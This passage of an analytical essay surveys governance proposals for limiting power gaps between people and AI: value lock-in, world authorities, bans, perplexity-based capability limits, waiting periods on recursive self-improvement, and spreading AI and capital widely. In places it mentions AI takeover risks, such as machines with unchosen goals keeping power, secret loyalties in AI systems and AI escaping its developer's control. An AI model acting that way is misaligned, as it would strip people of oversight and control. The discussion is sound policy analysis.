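Past tyrannies ended because rulers died, heirs changed course, subjects rebelled or foreign armies invaded. Bostrom thinks a singleton might last forever if surveillance, mind control and other security technologies could stop every internal challenge.

*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) describes how an institution could preserve its founders' values. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do practically all the intellectual work that people do. The founders could train AGI systems to understand and pursue their values, then store many copies in separate places. The institution could compare the copies and repair any that had changed. If people disagreed about what the founders meant, it could consult an unaltered copy, whereas a country today depends on new generations of judges to interpret its constitution.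 AI systems could also staff the institution, so it would not need human successors or obedient soldiers.

They conclude that an institution with enough power to defend itself could probably pursue the same goals for millions of years, and perhaps for trillions. This is a claim about what technology would allow, not a forecast that anyone will build such an institution. It also assumes that people will learn to give AI systems reliable and lasting goals. If they do not, an attempt at permanent rule might fail, but it might also leave power with machines whose goals nobody chose.

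In *Persistent Path-Dependence*, published by the research organisation Forethought, the philosopher William MacAskill tries to estimate how much of the future such developments could settle. He expects the variance in the value of the future, meaning how widely the possible outcomes are spread between good and bad, to fall by about a third this century. He attributes most of this fall to causes other than human extinction or disempowerment by AI.

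Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* summarises the mechanisms MacAskill has in mind, which include AGI-enforced institutions and a global concentration of power. A world authority run by AI would combine the two. MacAskill is not very confident that these developments will occur. His figure is a personal judgement and covers many other mechanisms, including the settlement of space, so it is not an estimate of the probability of a permanent world authority.

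In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, Robin Hanson argues that such an order could not last forever, because even a power that dominated Earth would face competition from expanding alien civilisations in roughly a billion years. That would not help people who lived under it before then. Hanson also observes that MacAskill's remedy for a different danger, the gradual triumph of whichever cultures are best at entrenching themselves, requires a central power that could stop change for a while and limit competition between values. Creating such a power out of fear of permanent domination would risk bringing about that outcome.

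### Who could overrule the enforcer

One safeguard is a limited mandate. A charter might allow the authority only to inspect large computing centres and shut down any AI above an agreed limit. Someone must decide whether each inspection or shutdown was lawful. If the authority decides for itself, the charter restrains it only as long as it chooses to comply. If a court decides, someone must be able to enforce the ruling against the authority. If the enforcer were an AI, designers could try to build the mandate into its goals, but people would need the power to overrule it if the designers made a mistake.

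A world authority could abuse its power even if it had few rules to enforce. Bostrom thinks a minimal singleton could operate without significantly disrupting people's lives. But to enforce even one rule against everybody, it would need to be able to find any violator and defeat the strongest. Its leaders could later use the same surveillance and force for other purposes. A short list of rules does make abuses easier to recognise, which is useful if someone has the power to stop them.

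Expiry dates would at least force the authority to justify continuing to exist. Forethought's *Better Futures* lists explicitly temporary commitments among its ways of keeping humanity's options open. But an authority that refused to leave on the agreed date would still have to be removed. Outsiders could do this without superior force if the authority depended on something they could withhold, such as money, spare parts or authorisation codes, but then they would be able to overrule it.

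If limits on AI were set to expire in ten years, rival states would also have reason to stockpile chips and train engineers now, and competition might resume as soon as the limits ended. Goertzel's Nanny would avoid this by handing control to a more intelligent AI when its own rule ended, but this would increase the disparity between humanity and its ruler.

All followers of Bostrom's moral code help to penalise those who break it, so there is no central enforcer to overrule. This works only while each agent needs the goodwill of the others. A mind that could prosper alone would lose little by ignoring the code, and a limit on differences in intelligence and power is mainly meant to restrain such minds.

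Dividing control is the closest thing to a check within the authority itself. Suppose five groups of countries each hold one key, and the authority can act only if enough of them agree. Suppose also that each key-holder has a 10 per cent chance of becoming corrupt, independently of the others. If any three keys are enough, corrupt holders have slightly less than a 1 per cent chance of being able to take control. If all five keys are necessary, that chance falls to 1 in 100,000, but there is a 41 per cent chance that at least one holder is corrupt and can block every action. An authority that is very hard to capture may therefore be easy to paralyse, which would leave it unable to prevent anything.

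These chances would be much worse if the holders were likely to become corrupt together. If all five relied on AI systems from one developer, a single secret loyalty in those systems could give one person every key. The holders would also need some way to stop the enforcer from acting without their keys. Separate armies would let them do this, but would also let them break away and resume the competition the authority was meant to end.

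## The case for bans and agreed limits

States can restrain one another without creating an authority above them. By joining the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, nearly every country has given up a class of weapons while keeping its own army and courts. Supporters of bans and limits on future minds want a similar system of treaties between states, national laws and promises between companies. Some proposals would ban the development of certain minds. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, would let AI advance but limit how far it gets ahead of people, while Dario Amodei, who runs the rival company Anthropic, would limit how fast it advances.

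### Freezing development

Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, made the broadest proposal in his 2000 magazine essay *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*. He wanted humanity to give up the most dangerous work in genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics, and to stop pursuing some kinds of knowledge. The restriction would apply to everyone, and he set no end date. He hoped that scientists and engineers would adopt a strict code of conduct and report colleagues who broke it. Dangerous knowledge is hard to separate from useful knowledge, because the same research on proteins or machine vision can serve both a hospital and a weapons laboratory.

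In 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation that studies the dangers of advanced AI, drafted a narrower treaty. People could keep using today's AI applications, but a coalition led by the United States and China would cap the computation used to train any model and forbid dangerous research. The halt would last until developers could proceed without risking human extinction, international instability or catastrophic misuse.

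Andrea Miotti, founder of the campaign group ControlAI, wants governments to prohibit superintelligence. In *A Narrow Path*, a 2024 plan, he and his colleagues propose that all countries forbid its development for 20 years and use that time to build institutions that could manage it. In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a bill in September 2026 that would permanently outlaw superintelligent AI. Casar describes its target as "AI too powerful for humans to control", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. An American law could not bind a laboratory in Beijing, so a permanent ban in the United States alone might be less effective than a temporary ban that all countries followed.

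Bans can also apply to changes in people. In 2002 the health law specialists George Annas, Lori Andrews and Rosario Isasi proposed a convention to preserve the human species. States that joined would make it a crime to start a pregnancy by cloning, or with an embryo or reproductive cells whose inheritable genes had been deliberately altered. The ban would have no end date. Annas and his colleagues feared that altered and unaltered people would come to see each other as different species, and that one group might enslave or slaughter the other. Their proposal would not cover enhancement by drugs or brain implants, so people could still become very unequal by those means.

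### Where to draw the line, and whom it favours

A ban on superintelligence has to take effect before anyone builds it. If the law forbids AI that people cannot control, a court might get proof of the offence only when nobody can switch the system off. Limiting training computation is more practical, because a developer can calculate the amount in advance. But a fixed cap would become looser every year as algorithms improve. If they become three times as efficient each year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, then after five years a developer could stay within the cap and still train a system that would once have needed 243 times as much computation. A treaty meant to freeze AI capabilities must therefore either keep lowering the cap or, like the institute's draft, restrict research too.

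In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that developers can build it safely.

The worry about authoritarian states applies only to a pause that leaves them out. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, therefore wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included every relevant party. If Amodei would support one, he and Miotti disagree mainly about whether states can reach such an agreement. Otherwise, they disagree about how safely anyone can build superintelligence, and Mowshowitz finds no explanation of Amodei's confidence about this.

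Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, proposes in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to convince China that America is serious, and then negotiate an agreement. If China seemed determined to race regardless, he would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without losing. This plan answers the worry about authoritarian states better than a permanent national ban does, because it allows for the possibility that they refuse.

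A freeze also preserves the inequalities that exist when it begins. The company with the best model would keep its lead, and so would the country with the most chips. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 had a similar effect, because it recognises as nuclear powers only states that had tested a device before 1967. In return, the other members were promised help with civil nuclear energy and that the nuclear powers would pursue disarmament. Countries that are behind in AI might likewise demand access to existing models before they agreed to stop. Without such a bargain, a treaty meant to prevent a huge gap between people and machines could make a smaller gap between countries permanent.

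### Limiting how far AI gets ahead

On 30 November 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far superintelligence can exceed people's capabilities. Their post, *People must remain in control of the future*, presents the limits as a way to keep building smarter AI without giving up human agency and freedom. According to the summary in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), the limits could rise as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and a developer could pass each capability threshold only after showing that it had adequate safeguards.

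OpenAI's limit could rise if people became more capable, whereas a freeze or a speed limit would stay the same. NDTV Profit (2026) reports that OpenAI also believes people could lose control of even a perfectly aligned system, one with exactly the goals its makers intended. Better alignment would therefore justify a higher limit but would not remove the need for one. Altman expects the ability to monitor and align AI to restrict progress at first. Soon afterwards, he thinks, society will have to decide how much smarter than people it is comfortable letting AI become.

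That decision depends on which people AI is compared with. Suppose a person without AI has an ability of 1, and the rule allows AI at most twice the ability of the people it is compared with. If those people work unaided, the limit is 2. Now suppose they can use AI, and each unit of the AI's ability adds 0.4 to their own. If the AI's ability is *A*, the rule becomes

*A* ≤ 2 × (1 + 0.4*A*),

which allows any value up to 10. If each unit added 0.5 instead, the rule would allow any value at all, because every improvement in AI would raise the limit by the same amount. Nobody can measure general ability on a scale like this. The example does show that a limit relative to AI-assisted people could rise very far, or disappear, without anyone's own mind improving.

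Comparing AI with unaided people avoids this problem but ignores a benefit of good tools. A scientist who uses AI to check another AI's work may be able to supervise a system she could not supervise alone. Another person might score just as well on an ordinary test of joint performance only because the AI does all the thinking. A sensible rule would count help that lets people understand and overrule AI, which such a test would not measure.

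A limit that compares AI with people must also specify whether those people are typical or exceptional. If the limit were based on the abilities of a few researchers with the best tools or implants, it could rise while most people's abilities stayed the same. AI could then move further ahead of most people without exceeding the limit.

### Perplexity as a yardstick

OpenAI proposes perplexity, alongside other tests, as the basis for its thresholds. Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts text. The model reads a passage one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word, and gives a probability to each possible next token. If the tokens that actually follow had probabilities *p*<sub>1</sub> to *p*<sub>n</sub>, the score is

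log-perplexity = −(ln *p*<sub>1</sub> + ln *p*<sub>2</sub> + … + ln *p*<sub>n</sub>) / *n*.

A lower score is better. A model that gave three successive tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.5 would score about 0.92. Its perplexity would be *e* to the power 0.92, or about 2.5, meaning that on average it was as uncertain as if choosing among 2.5 equally likely tokens.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued for this measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), eight days before Altman and Brockman's post. He wrote that modern AI mostly draws on a single process, training a very large predictor on a very large body of data, so the predictor's quality is the best guide to progress. OpenAI tests its models on text kept out of their training. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. Below 0.8,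 OpenAI saw major new abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity. A model at about 0.76 began to solve mathematical problems that had been open for years.

Pachocki wants developers to agree on a score that none will pass until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. One suitable milestone would be a successor to today's monitors, which check the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. He expects further major abilities at scores between 0.68 and 0.7 but does not know what they will be. This uncertainty is a reason for caution, but it also makes a safe limit hard to choose, because nobody predicted which abilities would appear at earlier scores.

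A more basic weakness is that perplexity measures only pretraining, when a model learns to predict text. Developers then train the model further to follow instructions and reason through problems, which can greatly improve its abilities without improving its perplexity. Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-5.2 scored little better than GPT-4, released almost three years earlier. OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from later training and the shift to reasoning models. If developers had agreed in 2023 not to go much beyond GPT-4's score, they could have kept the agreement and still made most of that progress.

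Scores from different companies are also hard to compare, partly because companies divide text into tokens differently. If one model splits a passage into 250 tokens with an average score of 0.8, and another splits it into 200 tokens with an average of 1.0, both have a total of 200. They predicted the passage equally well, but the first appears much better because its average is lower. Dividing the total by the text's length in bytes would correct this. Microsoft avoided the problem by testing its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's test text, divided into tokens in the same way. The model scored 0.819, which Microsoft considers roughly level with the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

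A model's score also depends on the choice of test text. A model trained mostly on computer code may score badly on novels and still be very good at research. A company close to an agreed limit would want a worse score, and could get one by concentrating its training on subjects that the test covered poorly. Researchers at Google DeepMind also warn that a low perplexity score does not prove that a model is accurate, as PYMNTS reports in *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.

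Perplexity is a particularly awkward measure of how far AI has got ahead of people, because people are bad at predicting the next token. In a 2022 experiment, Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found that humans did this worse than even small language models. By this measure, AI overtook people long before it could do most of their work. Perplexity can be used to track one company's models over time, but a legislator cannot use it to work out how much more intelligent than a person any of them is.

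A company could obey a limit on each model and still gain a large advantage in power by running a million copies. Preventing this would require a separate rule on how many copies one owner could run and what those copies could control.

### A limit without a number or an enforcer

Altman and Brockman do not propose a first limit. Constantin notes that they also do not say who would check that companies complied or what would happen to a company that didn't. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, adds that they give governments no role.

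OpenAI says that developers need shared rules so that cautious ones are not left behind, and that it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost". In the earlier two-actor game, a promise alone did not remove the temptation to enhance while the other side refrained. Publishing perplexity scores would let each company see part of what its rivals were doing, which would help those willing to hold back as long as the others did, but it would not restrain a company that preferred winning to mutual restraint.

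Choosing a limit may be easier than finding someone to enforce it. Developers could agree not to exceed the best score any of them has already reached until they have better monitoring. That limit would be somewhat arbitrary, but so are many speed limits. Its main drawback is that the leading developer would have the most to lose by signing, since the others could keep advancing until they caught up.

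### Limiting how fast AI advances

People who want to slow AI without stopping it often call this "pacing". In July 2026, 1,134 employees of OpenAI and other AI companies backed the letter *Pacing the Frontier*, and Amodei took up the term that autumn in two essays. The first proposed that companies admit outside evaluators, that democratic governments and industry jointly govern the pace of AI, and that the United States seek to cooperate with China on safety while keeping its export controls. The second outlined a law with five elements.

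Developers would have to assess the risks of every frontier model (one of the most capable in existence) when they began training it or using it internally. Government agencies, or testers they license, would examine these models and could block a release or even a training run. Independent evaluators would work inside the companies with much the same access as employees, which Parekh compares to bank supervision. A waiting period would slow recursive self-improvement. A qualified agency would hold back models that reached a given level of capability without safety and security to match.

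Amodei earlier considered limiting the computing power that companies spend on improving capabilities. He now prefers capability thresholds because they reward developers for making models safer. Parekh observes that thresholds, together with the power to block training, would come close to requiring a licence to train. An agency with that power could stop a model no matter how slowly its developer had worked, so Amodei's plan would allow a conditional halt to development as well as a limit on its speed.

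Mowshowitz supports these elements but doubts they would be strong enough as described. A company could satisfy the letter of the law with a risk report that revealed little. Major developers already test their models before release, so a legal duty to test would change little unless bad results had consequences. He also says companies withhold from evaluators some of what an employee would see, to protect trade secrets.

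The most novel element is the waiting period. For an initial 60 to 90 days, the law would forbid developers to use a significantly more capable frontier model to improve the capabilities of later ones. An agency could lengthen the wait substantially. The rule is meant to separate ordinary assistance, such as the data filtering and faster calculations companies have used AI for over the years, from what Amodei calls "full" recursive self-improvement, in which an AI builds its successor, and that one builds the next, without human intervention or understanding. He thinks AI may soon be capable of this and that no company should do it.

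Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait after it trains each model that advances the frontier. Gupta reports in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI 'speed limits', delays next frontier model* that the company has also postponed pretraining its next frontier model until January 2027. Amodei puts this one-time delay at six weeks or more.

A waiting period sets a minimum time between generations of models. If each model has to help build the next, a 90-day wait allows at most four new generations a year, a 60-day wait six, and a 14-day wait 26. Suppose, for illustration, that each generation doubled the speed of research. Research could then accelerate at most 16-fold in a year with a 90-day wait, 64-fold with a 60-day wait, and about 67 million-fold with a 14-day wait, so the shortest wait would be no practical restraint. Training also takes time, so there would be fewer generations in practice.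 The wait would not limit how much each generation improved on the last, and one very large improvement could still open a wide gap.

### How much time a wait would buy

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström considers Anthropic's wait almost worthless. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that six more generations of its models will pass before the company can no longer stop its AI from taking control. He also assumes that no progress occurs during the waits. The total delay is then

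6 × 14 = 84 days,

or less than three months. He thinks six generations may be far too many, which would make the delay even shorter. He compares Amodei to someone who drives through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 kilometres an hour and offers to slow down to 85.

The same calculation gives 360 days for a 60-day wait and 540 days for a 90-day wait, or about 12 to 18 months. That is close to the "extra year or two" that Amodei hoped to gain in his first essay. But the calculation assumes that progress stops during a wait, which favors Amodei's case, because researchers can continue working with the previous model.

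In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) account for this by using the AI Futures Project's model of how AI might speed up its own development. They find that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait would delay it by 37, less than half the delay you get by multiplying each wait by six. The delays are shorter because researchers can keep working with the old AI model during each wait. If a new AI model makes research 1.5 times as fast, researchers do as much in 60 days with the old one as they would have done in 40 days with the new one. They therefore lose 20 days per generation, or 120 days over six generations.

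These forecasts depend on uncertain assumptions about how much AI will speed up research, but the reason for the shortfall does not depend on them. During a wait, developers lose only the new model's advantage over the one they already have. If the delay grew in proportion to the wait, Gould and Bostock's result for 60 days implies that a year's delay would require a wait of nearly six months. So the power to lengthen the wait may matter more than its initial length.

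Anthropic's rule restricts research on capabilities, so its safety researchers can use the new model at once while capabilities researchers use the old one. Even a short wait could therefore do more to help safety research catch up than its length suggests. This only works if the company can separate the two kinds of research, which is difficult when a better way to train models to follow instructions also makes them more useful.

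If the rule applied only to models with "significantly greater" capabilities, a developer might avoid the waiting period by releasing several small improvements instead of one large one. A regulator could prevent this by comparing each new model with the last one that completed the waiting period, rather than with its immediate predecessor.

Häggström also objects that Amodei wants the law to require everyone to wait 60 to 90 days but will not adopt that wait alone. He argues that anyone who might be on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it, whatever rivals do. Amodei thinks that a company near the front can pull others towards safer practices, and that it would lose some of this influence by falling behind. Amodei's argument is reasonable if rivals do copy those practices and this gains enough time. Lifland thinks the time gained will not be enough, because making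 the risk very small would take many years of slower progress.

### What each limit does to each gap

The table shows how each rule, if fully obeyed, would affect the gaps between people and AI systems, between people or firms, and between states.

| Rule | People and AI systems | People or firms with different access | States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze on everyone | Stops growing | Today's leaders stay ahead | Today's leaders stay ahead |
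| Limit relative to people, on everyone | Grows only as far as the limit | Narrows as others reach the limit | Narrows as others reach the limit |
| Waiting period for everyone | Grows more slowly | Changes little | Changes little |
| Any of these, on leaders only | Grows later | Narrows while others catch up | Narrows if the leaders are in one country |

The table compares the abilities of AI systems, but differences in power may not match differences in ability. If two firms both reached a limit on the intelligence of their models, the one with more computing power could still run more copies and take over more of the economy. A freeze on AI would also not stop the owners of existing systems from growing richer.

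A limit on leading developers alone narrows their lead over rivals but only delays the gap between people and AI. Suppose the leading company would build a superintelligent system in January 2028 and its nearest rival would build an equal one in January 2029. A law that delayed only the leader by a year would bring them level. People would still face the same superintelligence a year later, and both companies would have it.

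The delay could be longer if the rivals depend on the leader. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese AI is six to seven months behind American AI, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if Chinese companies could not follow American ones so closely. Chinese companies learn from the outputs of American models, from published research and from methods that others have shown to work. If American companies slowed down, their Chinese rivals would have less to copy and would probably slow down too. ChinaTalk concludes that limits on computing power or automated research would shrink the United States' lead, but probably not eliminate it.

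This makes a national speed limit safer for the country that adopts it than Amodei's critics who fear losing to China tend to assume. But a lead of six or seven months is far shorter than the many years of slower progress that Lifland wants, so he thinks an international agreement is probably necessary.

Limits on people and limits on AI can also work against each other. The convention that Annas and his colleagues proposed would prevent one kind of gap between people, but unenhanced people would fall further behind AI if it kept improving. OpenAI's proposal ties the limit on AI partly to people's abilities, and the convention would remove one way to raise them. A government that wanted both rules would have to accept less capable AI, or rely on education and better tools to raise people's abilities.

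## The case for spreading capability and ownership widely

Some people would try to close the gap by raising everyone else while the most capable AI keeps improving. They would give as many people as possible strong AI systems, the computers that run them and a share of the wealth they produce. A company or government can start doing this alone, whereas it would need its rivals' consent for a treaty.

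The history of weapons offers some precedent for power spreading with technology. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025), a series of essays on AI and political power, recounts that bronze was so scarce that it could equip only a small elite of chariot warriors, who dominated the battlefield. Iron was plentiful enough to arm a large part of the population. Massed infantry replaced the chariots, power spread more widely and economic inequality fell. AI could spread power as iron did if strong models can run on laptops, or concentrate it as bronze did if they need vast data centres.

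### Defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, favours speeding up technologies that make defence easier than attack, as long as they do not depend on giving a central authority more power. The title of his essay *d/acc* (2025) stands for "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration", where "differential" means speeding up some technologies more than others.

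He imagines a new virus in 2042. Most buildings already filter their air, pocket testers detect the virus from a single breath, and any modern medical facility can make a vaccine from published instructions. About 60 per cent of people wear a mask when their tester beeps and stay at home if they are infected, which is enough to end the outbreak. The arithmetic is plausible. If each case would otherwise infect three people and filtering halves that, each case infects 1.5. If masks and isolation then prevented 60 per cent of those infections, each case would infect 0.6 people, and an outbreak shrinks whenever that number is below 1.

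Buterin thinks the programme fails if any part is missing. Without better defences, people stay exposed to attack until a catastrophe happens or somebody offers protection and stays in charge permanently. If control is centralised, whoever holds it becomes a danger. And if defenders try to stop technology from advancing, anyone who breaks the rules gains an advantage.

Defensive technology mainly limits what a more capable actor can do to others. Secure software and clean air give a country less to fear from a cleverer neighbour, but they don't make it any cleverer. In the earlier two-actor game, better defences for the side that refrained made inequality stable. Buterin hopes to keep people level with AI in a different way, by building AI as tools now and later connecting people to it through brain–computer interfaces.

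### Open weights and AI for everyone

Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, would spread capability more directly. Drago and Laine worry about a period in which an AI worker costs about $20,000 a year, which a company would pay to replace an employee but few individuals could afford. Open models push AI companies to lower prices. A small business can also train an open model on its own specialist knowledge without handing it to an AI company.

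The developer of a hosted model can close an account or change what the model will do, but nobody can recall copies that people have downloaded. That permanence appeals to people who fear concentrated power, though it alarms those more worried about misuse. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, recalls that OpenAI was once nervous about releasing the weights of GPT-2, an early language model, and calls this "a misplaced worry". But GPT-2 was a weak model, so its harmlessness is thin evidence about strong ones. Open models also trail the best closed ones, so a policy of open weights would still leave the newest abilities with their makers for a time.

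OpenAI states a similar aim but would pursue it largely through its own products. In *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and Pachocki (2026) say they do not want power "concentrated among a few companies, governments, or individuals", and one of their three main goals is a "personal AGI" for everyone on Earth. If that AGI ran on OpenAI's computers, OpenAI would still decide what it could do and whether it kept running. Another goal is an automated AI researcher, and OpenAI could run far more copies of it than any customer could.

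### One model, a thousand copies

Suppose everyone receives the same AI system, and each copy does ten units of work a day, while a person does one. Ann can afford enough hardware to run one copy, and Ben can afford enough to run a thousand. Ann's daily output rises from 1 unit to 11, and Ben's rises from 1 to 10,001. Ann is much better off, but Ben, who used to be her equal, can now do about 909 times as much. Their AI systems are equally intelligent, so the whole gap in power comes from the hardware.

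Before AI existed, a rich person could hire a thousand people, but Drago and Laine point out that talent is hard to buy. It is scarce, employers often fail to recognise it, and the best people may care more about their work than about pay. Employees can also refuse orders or leave. Anyone who can pay for the chips could avoid all these difficulties by copying a proven AI worker.

A thousand copies of a mind may be worth much less than a thousand times one copy, because they may all make the same mistakes or lack the same fact. If output grew with the square root of the number of copies, a thousand copies would do about 32 times the work of one. Drago and Laine know of no general argument that the returns to intelligence either rise or diminish, but they say the returns can be very high in races, such as to be first to a scientific discovery.

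Giving everyone an allotment of computing power would narrow the relative gap. If each allotment could run another 110 copies, Ann could do 1,111 units a day and Ben 11,101, about ten times as much. The absolute gap would stay at 9,990 units. Ann might also sell her allotment to Ben if she needed money.

Altman wants everyone to have AI systems "with a lot of compute power", and Drago and Laine hope that every home will eventually have a GPU, the type of chip that runs most AI. These chips are expensive, and data centres use them more cheaply by handling many people's requests together. A share of a data centre would therefore cost less than a chip at home, but the operator could cut people off. Drago and Laine suggest technology that lets users verify that their work in a data centre is private and secure, but this would not guarantee continued access.

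### Why powerful people might stop needing everyone else

Ann might not earn a living from her one copy if Ben's thousand could do the same work. Drago and Laine argue that states and companies look after ordinary people because those people generate taxes and profits and can vote or rebel. A government builds schools partly to produce workers it can tax. If AI replaced those workers, the government would lose this reason to invest in them. Drago and Laine call this the intelligence curse, after the resource curse that keeps many people poor in countries rich in oil or minerals.

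They expect companies first to stop hiring junior staff, then to lay people off and automate management, because firms that refused would lose to cheaper rivals. Governments would come to rely on taxes from AI companies and the firms that use AI. In 2022, corporate taxes supplied on average only 11.5 per cent of revenue in OECD countries, most of which are rich. A large rise in that share would be a warning sign. A government that used such taxes to pay everyone an income might fall behind a rival that spent the money on more AI.

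Resource wealth affects countries differently. Drago and Laine quote a comparison by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog of Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which had similar resource income per person and each had a single ruler from the 1970s. Child deaths in Oman fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while infant deaths in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109. Rulers who fear revolt, as Oman's did, have reason to be generous. Norway managed its oil better still, but it was already a stable democracy when it found oil.

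These cases weaken any claim that the curse is automatic. Drago and Laine answer that AI surveillance and autonomous drones could remove the threat of revolt, so countries need strong democratic institutions before AI replaces their workers. They also want developers to build AI that assists people, to keep human labour valuable for longer. Later, each person would own AI agents that act on that person's judgement and earn them income. To keep people in charge, the law would forbid AI systems from owning assets or sitting on company boards.

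### When capital replaces labour

In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel (2025) consider it hopeless to try to keep human labour permanently necessary, because rising wages would make it more and more profitable to build machines that could replace workers. They therefore ask who would own the machines.

Trammell and Patel begin with the economist Thomas Piketty, who argued that wealth tends to concentrate over generations because the rich save more and earn higher returns. They think he was wrong about the past, because extra hammers are of little use without people to use them. When rich people accumulated capital, returns therefore fell and wages rose, which kept inequality in check. If robots can replace the workers, that check disappears and nearly all income eventually goes to the owners of capital.

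Economists measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and close to 1 if one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. Trammell and Patel estimate that it is well over 0.9 for publicly traded shares. They suggest that the figure for income might settle at about 0.95 after full automation, even if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same return. The highest national figure on record is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. Poor countries would also lose their usual way of catching up, which is to import equipment that makes their workers more productive.

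Different saving habits would widen the gap further. If two equally rich families both earn a 20 per cent return each year, but one reinvests half of it and the other nine-tenths, the second will be about 33 times as rich as the first after 50 years. Giving everyone equal shares in AI companies once would therefore not keep their wealth equal for long.

### Taxing and sharing capital

Trammell and Patel favour repeated redistribution through a steeply progressive tax on capital. They would tax large inheritances especially heavily and subsidise small ones. People seem to care less about what they leave to their heirs than about what they spend themselves, so an inheritance tax should do less to discourage saving than other taxes on capital.

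Owners could avoid a national capital tax by investing abroad. Suppose an investor has equal amounts in two countries and, when one raises its tax, puts all new investment into the other. At a return of 5 per cent, the low-tax country would hold twice as much of the investor's capital as the high-tax one after about a decade. At 100 per cent, this would take no more than a year. The low-tax country might soon become too rich and strong for others to punish, so an effective capital tax may need almost as much international agreement as a limit on AI. Land cannot be moved abroad, but Trammell and Patel put natural resources at no more than about 5 per cent of income, which is too little for a tax on them to contain inequality.

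Governments could also help small savers pool their money, or make it harder for fast-growing companies to stay private. At the extreme, the state could own all capital and pay everyone an equal income. Trammell and Patel also mention a 2025 proposal by Bostrom to merge the leading AI projects into a few publicly traded companies that governments would regulate like utilities. Anyone could then buy shares and receive dividends, but fewer people would direct the most powerful AI, and small shareholders would have hardly any say.

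Another approach is to cap what investors can earn. OpenAI once limited them to 100 times their investment, with any further profit going to its non-profit arm. In Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, Scott Alexander praised this arrangement and regretted that OpenAI planned to change it. The planned change suggests that a company may reconsider such a cap when it expects large profits.

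### Doubts about a permanent aristocracy

In a reply to an essay that became part of *The Intelligence Curse*, Alexander doubts that today's rich would remain the richest forever. He thinks it fairly likely that voters would tax immortal, idle billionaires once the economy no longer needed them. Some fortunes would also shrink as they were divided among many heirs. And people might settle the galaxy, which has about 400 billion stars, while there are only about 3,000 billionaires today, so most settlers might never meet anyone much richer than themselves.

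Alexander also imagines a period in which investments grow a thousandfold in a year. Someone who invested half of a $50,000 basic income would have $25 million a year later, while a billionaire would have a trillion dollars. The saver would live very well, which matters if the worry is poverty, but the billionaire would still be 40,000 times as rich and could outbid the saver for anything scarce, including political influence. Alexander therefore suggests that governments check whom AI models are instructed to obey when their makers and the elected government conflict.

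Other critics dispute the premises. According to Slashdot's *Stratechery Pushes Back on AI Capital Dystopia Predictions*, the technology analyst Ben Thompson thinks it is contradictory to assume that AI will do everything while property law stays the same. He also expects people to find new kinds of valuable work, as they did when farming declined. His point about property applies to small owners too, because their shares are worth little if nobody enforces their ownership claims. A reader's comment on Trammell and Patel's essay predicts that AI systems will come to own the capital because they will know more than human investors.

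Economists also need to settle narrower questions before anyone can be confident. Brian Albrecht mentions three of them in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (Economic Forces, 2026): how easily machines can replace workers, how fast equipment wears out and who really pays a tax on capital.

### The means of mass harm

The main objection to spreading capability is that some people would use it to kill. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (2020), Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn warn that superintelligence could make possible a "doomsday device", perhaps a biological one, that is cheap and easy to build once somebody has invented it. Preventing this could require extreme new forms of surveillance and restraint.

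Suppose one person in 100 million would use such a device. If 1,000 people could build one, the chance that any of them would use it is about 1 in 100,000. If all eight billion people could build one, about 80 would use it. Wide access could therefore make its use nearly certain, even though almost everyone is decent.

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* describes a drastic way to stop dangerous behaviour. Everyone would wear a tag with cameras and microphones, AI would check the recordings, and officials would send police or drones to intervene. Drago and Laine reject this because centralised power of that kind has rarely stayed benevolent. The surveillance system would also create the same disparity of power as a world authority.

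Trammell and Patel see some value in a widely shared ability to do damage. People whose labour was worthless might keep political influence if they could still cause enough trouble, though Trammell and Patel hope they would not be able to devastate the world. The same reader objects that biological weapons mostly endanger people and would do little to a state run by machines. The threat of such weapons would also give that state a reason to control its population more tightly. This objection is persuasive because a threat protects people only if it would hurt those who might oppress them.

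### Spreading defence first

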